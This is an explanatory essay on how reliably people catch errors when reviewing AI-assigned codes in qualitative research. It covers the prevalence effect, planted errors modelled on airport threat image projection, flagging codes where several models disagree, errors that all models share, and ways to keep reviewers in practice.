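Suppose two researchers each review 100 labels and reject 17. The first researcher's set contains 17 wrong labels, and she rejects all 17. The second researcher's set contains 40 wrong labels, and he rejects 12 of them along with five correct ones. Their rejection rates are identical, although the first researcher found every mistake and the second found 30% of them.

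Calculating d requires knowing which suggestions were wrong. None of the evaluations of Scholastic, DeTAILS, SQuID or ITA–GPT planted known errors or scored the researchers' results against independent coding of the same text, so they provide no detection rate. ITA–GPT's users caught some real problems, but nobody counted the ones they missed.

Interviews and logs of people's changes suited the aims of these studies. Wu and colleagues wanted to observe people's first encounter with AI groupings. They left out a manual comparison because a full affinity diagram takes days or weeks and often involves several people negotiating. Nyaaba and colleagues thought earlier work had concentrated on output quality and usability, so they chose to study how researchers revise AI codes rather than what those researchers concluded about Ghanaian colleges. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether their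 tool was usable and how it supported or limited researchers' judgement.

A comparison is more practical than it looks. Choi and colleagues made one with tasks that took hours rather than weeks. Their experts used an agreed list of topics, and comparing two diagrams whose groups have different names would be harder. But SQuID's participants had already analysed their own data by hand, so each had an independent version. Wu and colleagues asked about these versions in interviews, and two participants said that the AI's groups were very close to their own. An item-by-item comparison would have shown where the two versions differed, and the participants could then have said which one they now thought was right.

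In *Effects of Collaboration on the Performance of Interactive Theme Discovery Systems*, Chen, Srinivas and colleagues tested three interactive tools and did have other people check the results. They drew 200 documents at random from each experiment. Two annotators judged whether the assigned themes were correct, and a third settled their disagreements. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.63, so a fair number of cases were debatable. Still, outside judges can evidently assess theme assignments.

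The people who used the tools often felt that the starting topics had harmed their coding. The annotators' check can't confirm this, because they judged only the finished assignments, where a wrong theme could have come from the software or the person. To identify the source, a team would need to save the software's initial output and have the same annotators judge that too.

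## Flagged disagreements and planted errors as aids to attention

A more accurate AI leaves a reviewer fewer errors to find, but can make her more likely to miss the ones that remain. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often targets appeared in a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how rare the targets are, so it could affect a reviewer who has just started.

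Better AI would still be worth having because fewer errors would get past reviewers, but the reviewers would get much less for their effort. Suppose they missed wrong codes at the same rates, 7% when half the codes are wrong and 30% when 1% are. Reading 1,000 codes, they would correct 465 errors and miss 35 at the higher error rate, but correct only seven and miss three at the lower one.

Current tools make many mistakes, but that may not help reviewers catch the rarer kinds. Reviewers changed Consult's themes on more than a quarter of the welfare responses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, point to earlier experiments in which detection depended on how rare each particular target was, rather than how rare targets were overall. A reviewer who corrects stretched codes all day might therefore still miss an occasional reversed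 sentiment.

The effect is also hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at and making them wait before answering. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task and only one improved detection. The successful change was to interrupt the search with bursts of images in which targets were common, and tell people after each one whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

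### False threats in airport screening

Airports already mix false targets into real work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message tells screeners when they have found a false threat or failed to find it in time. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* gives two reasons for using the system: it keeps officers attentive and lets the agency evaluate them. At many European airports, screeners who find too few false threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

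Becker and colleagues tested how planted targets affect attention in four experiments with students, who searched for a T among Ls and, in three of the experiments, also for an O among Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. In the last experiment, the researchers mixed 50 extra images with targets into 150 ordinary ones. One letter was the target in 80% of the extra images and the other in 20%. In the ordinary images, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, where every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one.

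Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had been finding most often, which suggested a reason for this result. The planted targets had apparently changed what people looked for without making them search more thoroughly.

Evidence from working screeners is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. The two groups of airports could have differed in other ways, and performance data for threat image projection are classified. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so this result does not rule out a benefit for someone who works alone.

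Scores on false threats may also overstate how well screeners would find real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags. Screeners typically find 80% to 90% of false threats, but some may be recognising the editing. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* called the reliability and validity of such scores "still poorly researched and not confirmed".

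A coding team could plant errors more convincingly than an airport can. It could take comments that two people had independently coded the same way, change one code in each, and add them to the reviewer's queue. The planted errors would provide the detection rate that the studies of DeTAILS and SQuID lacked. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and corrects 90 real ones. If the real errors were equally hard to find, there were about 150 of them (90 / 0.6), and 60 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be from 36% to 81%, so there could have been between about 110 and 250 real errors originally.

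Becker's results suggest that the choice of planted errors matters a lot. A team that planted absurd codes would train its reviewers to look for them. It would do better to plant the errors it most fears missing, such as stretched definitions and wrongly unticked boxes, and remove the planted errors before counting the themes.

### Where six models disagree

Planted errors may keep a reviewer alert, but they don't tell her where the real errors are. Disagreement between models might. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of online maths tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook of 29 tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or an example. The researchers took the codebook's earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks by tutors. They scored the disagreement over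 each remark as

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose code c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models choose the same code and 1 if they choose six different ones. An even split between two codes gives 0.39, and an even split among three gives 0.61.

The researchers then picked 12 codes, some heavily disputed and some hardly disputed, and selected ten remarks for each. A remark was eligible if at least one model had given it that code. The software chose the remarks one at a time, each time taking the one that added the most rival codes to the set and using D only to break ties. This gave the experts a range of confusions to resolve instead of ten examples of the same one.

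The experts tried three ways of improving the codebook, each with its own screen:

- Checking revisions: the experts saw original entries beside versions that an AI had rewritten using the disputed remarks. They could accept, reject or edit each change.
- Answering questions: an AI asked where the boundaries of each code lay, and the experts wrote answers without seeing the transcripts.
- Coding disputed remarks: the experts saw a highlighted remark in its conversation, chose a code and explained their choice. They did not see any model's answer.

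GPT-5.6 Sol used the experts' answers, and later their codes and explanations, to write new versions of the codebook. The six original models then applied every version to 4,032 other remarks, for which the experts had already agreed on codes. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Codebook | Matches with the experts' codes | F1 | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | 0.536 | – |
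| Revised by AI alone | 53.1% | 0.547 | None |
| Experts checked the AI's revisions | 53.7% | 0.557 | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answered questions | 60.5% | 0.613 | 3.0 hours |
| Experts coded disputed remarks | 64.9% | 0.658 | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' final version after six months | 57.8% | 0.583 | About 300 hours |

Experts achieved almost nothing by checking the AI's revisions. Coding 120 disputed remarks produced a better codebook for the models than six months of expert revision had. The gain was largest for the most disputed third of the codes, where F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568. The experts rated coding the remarks the least mentally demanding of the three methods, at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5 for checking revisions and 7 for answering questions.

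Endsley and Kiris's account of passive processing would predict this, but the experiment did not isolate passive processing as the cause. The experts always checked revisions first and coded remarks last, and they spent about three times as long on the coding. Their codes also led to changes in 24 entries, whereas they reviewed only 12 of the AI's revisions.

The comparison with 300 hours needs even more caution because that figure covers the whole project, including coding the remarks used in the test. The experts also already had six months of experience when they did the three-hour task, so the comparison cannot show that newcomers could skip those months. He and colleagues acknowledge that faster revision gives experts less time to learn from the data.

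Another possibility is that models follow instructions better when a model has written them. Rewriting by AI alone did not improve accuracy, so the experts' judgements must have contributed something. But nobody tested an AI rewrite of the experts' final codebook, which would have been a fairer comparison.

Disagreement did help to identify difficult remarks. On 825 remarks that the experts had coded earlier, the majority choice of three models was less accurate when the models disagreed more. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two AI coders debate the cases they disagreed on and found, seemingly in conflict with this result, that intense, unresolved debates went with higher accuracy. The results could both be right, because a debate is different from a set of independent votes, but a team should check how disagreement relates to accuracy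 in its own set-up before relying on it.

### Sorting codes by risk

Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, use disagreement to decide which codes people should review. They had four models, each in two versions, decide whether ten categories applied to 71 interview segments. They then calculated a risk score

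S = 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4d

where c is the models' average stated confidence and d measures how evenly their votes split. Their workflow accepts an estimated 35% of the codes without review, gives 15% a light check and sends 50% for full review. Experts who audited 242 of the automatically accepted codes overturned fewer than 5%.

Confidence and diversity together explained 98% of the variation in how closely the models agreed, but this is less impressive because the researchers calculated diversity and agreement from the same votes. The result also does not show that either signal identifies wrong codes. Stated confidence is especially suspect, since CAT's users got no warning from token probabilities.

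Zhao and Liu also asked three experts to judge 266 codes on which the AI panel and the original human coders disagreed. The experts sided with the panel's majority in 87.6% of cases. This agrees with the RAND team's finding that many apparent AI errors were human departures from the codebook. But the 266 disputes were between people and AI, so they do not show whether disagreement between models is a good guide for reviewers. The experts also had no reason to look at codes on which the original coders and the panel had made the same mistake.

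### Errors that every model makes

Any system that flags disagreement will miss errors that all the models share. If the mother says she doesn't need to see the doctor that often and every model codes her comment at face value, D is 0 and no expert sees it. Zhao and Liu recognise that a confident, unanimous panel can have blind spots and propose diversity as an additional signal, but a unanimous panel has no diversity to measure.

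Running one model repeatedly offers less protection than using several. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 ten times on each transcript to find unstable codes for people to review, but they caution that a consistent code can still be wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, a model agreed with itself at a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90 when told to imitate different experts, whereas different models imitating the same expert reached only 0.48 to 0.64. Models from several companies therefore expose more disagreements, but they still miss some of the same things, as they did in the study of teachers' messages.

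In an invented example, an AI has assigned 10,000 codes, and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. Other models dispute 1,500 of the codes, including 300 of the wrong ones, which leaves 200 errors among the 8,500 undisputed codes. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors she reads if she spends nine seconds on each code, and 85% if she spends a minute.

| Plan | Codes read | Hours | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
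|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything quickly | 10,000 | 25 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Read disputed codes closely | 1,500 | 25 | 300 | 255 | 245 |
| Read disputed codes and 300 random undisputed codes closely | 1,800 | 30 | 307 | 261 | 239 |

Reading the disputed codes closely catches 55 more errors in the same time. This depends on how many errors the models disagree about. If s is the share of errors that they dispute, close reading catches more when

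0.85 × s > 0.40

or when s is above about 0.47. If the models share more than 53% of the errors, the reviewer would do better to read everything quickly.

The random sample takes five hours and catches only about six errors, but it is the reviewer's only evidence about the other 8,500 codes. Six errors in 300 suggest about 170 among the undisputed codes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 370. The estimate is imprecise, but it would stop the team from assuming that unanimous codes were correct. The six errors might also have a common cause, such as models taking polite understatement literally, which the team could then look for in other comments.

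The prevalence effect could strengthen the case for flagging. One in five disputed codes is wrong, compared with one in 20 overall, so flagging would make the reviewer encounter errors more often. In the random sample, only about one in 40 codes is wrong, so she might catch fewer than the assumed 85% of errors. Planting some errors in the sample would help the team measure how many she catches.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

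Better AI can also weaken review by making human skill seem less worth maintaining. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organisation that uses an automated checker and human expertise to find errors. When the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their numerical illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3%. But when the checker first fails, the organisation detects 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for one that had a weaker checker and kept its staff in practice.

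These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace. But the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so reminding managers about deskilling may not be enough. Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice instead. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in 90 days. However, the study of Boeing 747 pilots suggested that practice has to include the thinking that people are losing.

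*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures for people who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It is a position paper and does not test the measures, and the evidence it cites is stronger for some than for others.

To sustain attention, they recommend enforced breaks, citing research by Helton and Russell on rest and vigilance. They also recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, citing the cognitive forcing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, although recording a view first did not protect people in the heart-sound study. They suggest that missing a planted error, which they call a canary, could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. For this they cite Hofer and Schwaninger, and *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by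 Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. Both papers are about measuring screeners' performance, not whether planting errors preserves skill.

They also suggest auditing past decisions and tracking whether reviewers spend less time or disagree less often as they tire. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. A reviewer who knows that her manager counts corrections can easily make unnecessary ones.

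To preserve skill, they want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI and to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They cite work by Upol Ehsan and colleagues on harms to workers that develop without obvious symptoms to support regular practice, and research on boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles to support rotation. Their wider claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" relies partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, but the Norwegian study suggests the claim is too strong as a general rule.

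Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while a plan is under way. This reply is persuasive for agents but less so for coded text, which a reviewer can reread at her own pace. Their warning about training on human approvals applies more directly. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train the next model on them, that model will learn to repeat the mistakes in codes that tired reviewers accepted without reading.

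Regular work without AI is probably their most useful proposal for a coding team, though the evidence for it is indirect. The reviewer in the worked example could code the comments in her random sample before seeing the models' codes. This would give her five hours of practice and the team a set of independent codes for finding errors that the models share.
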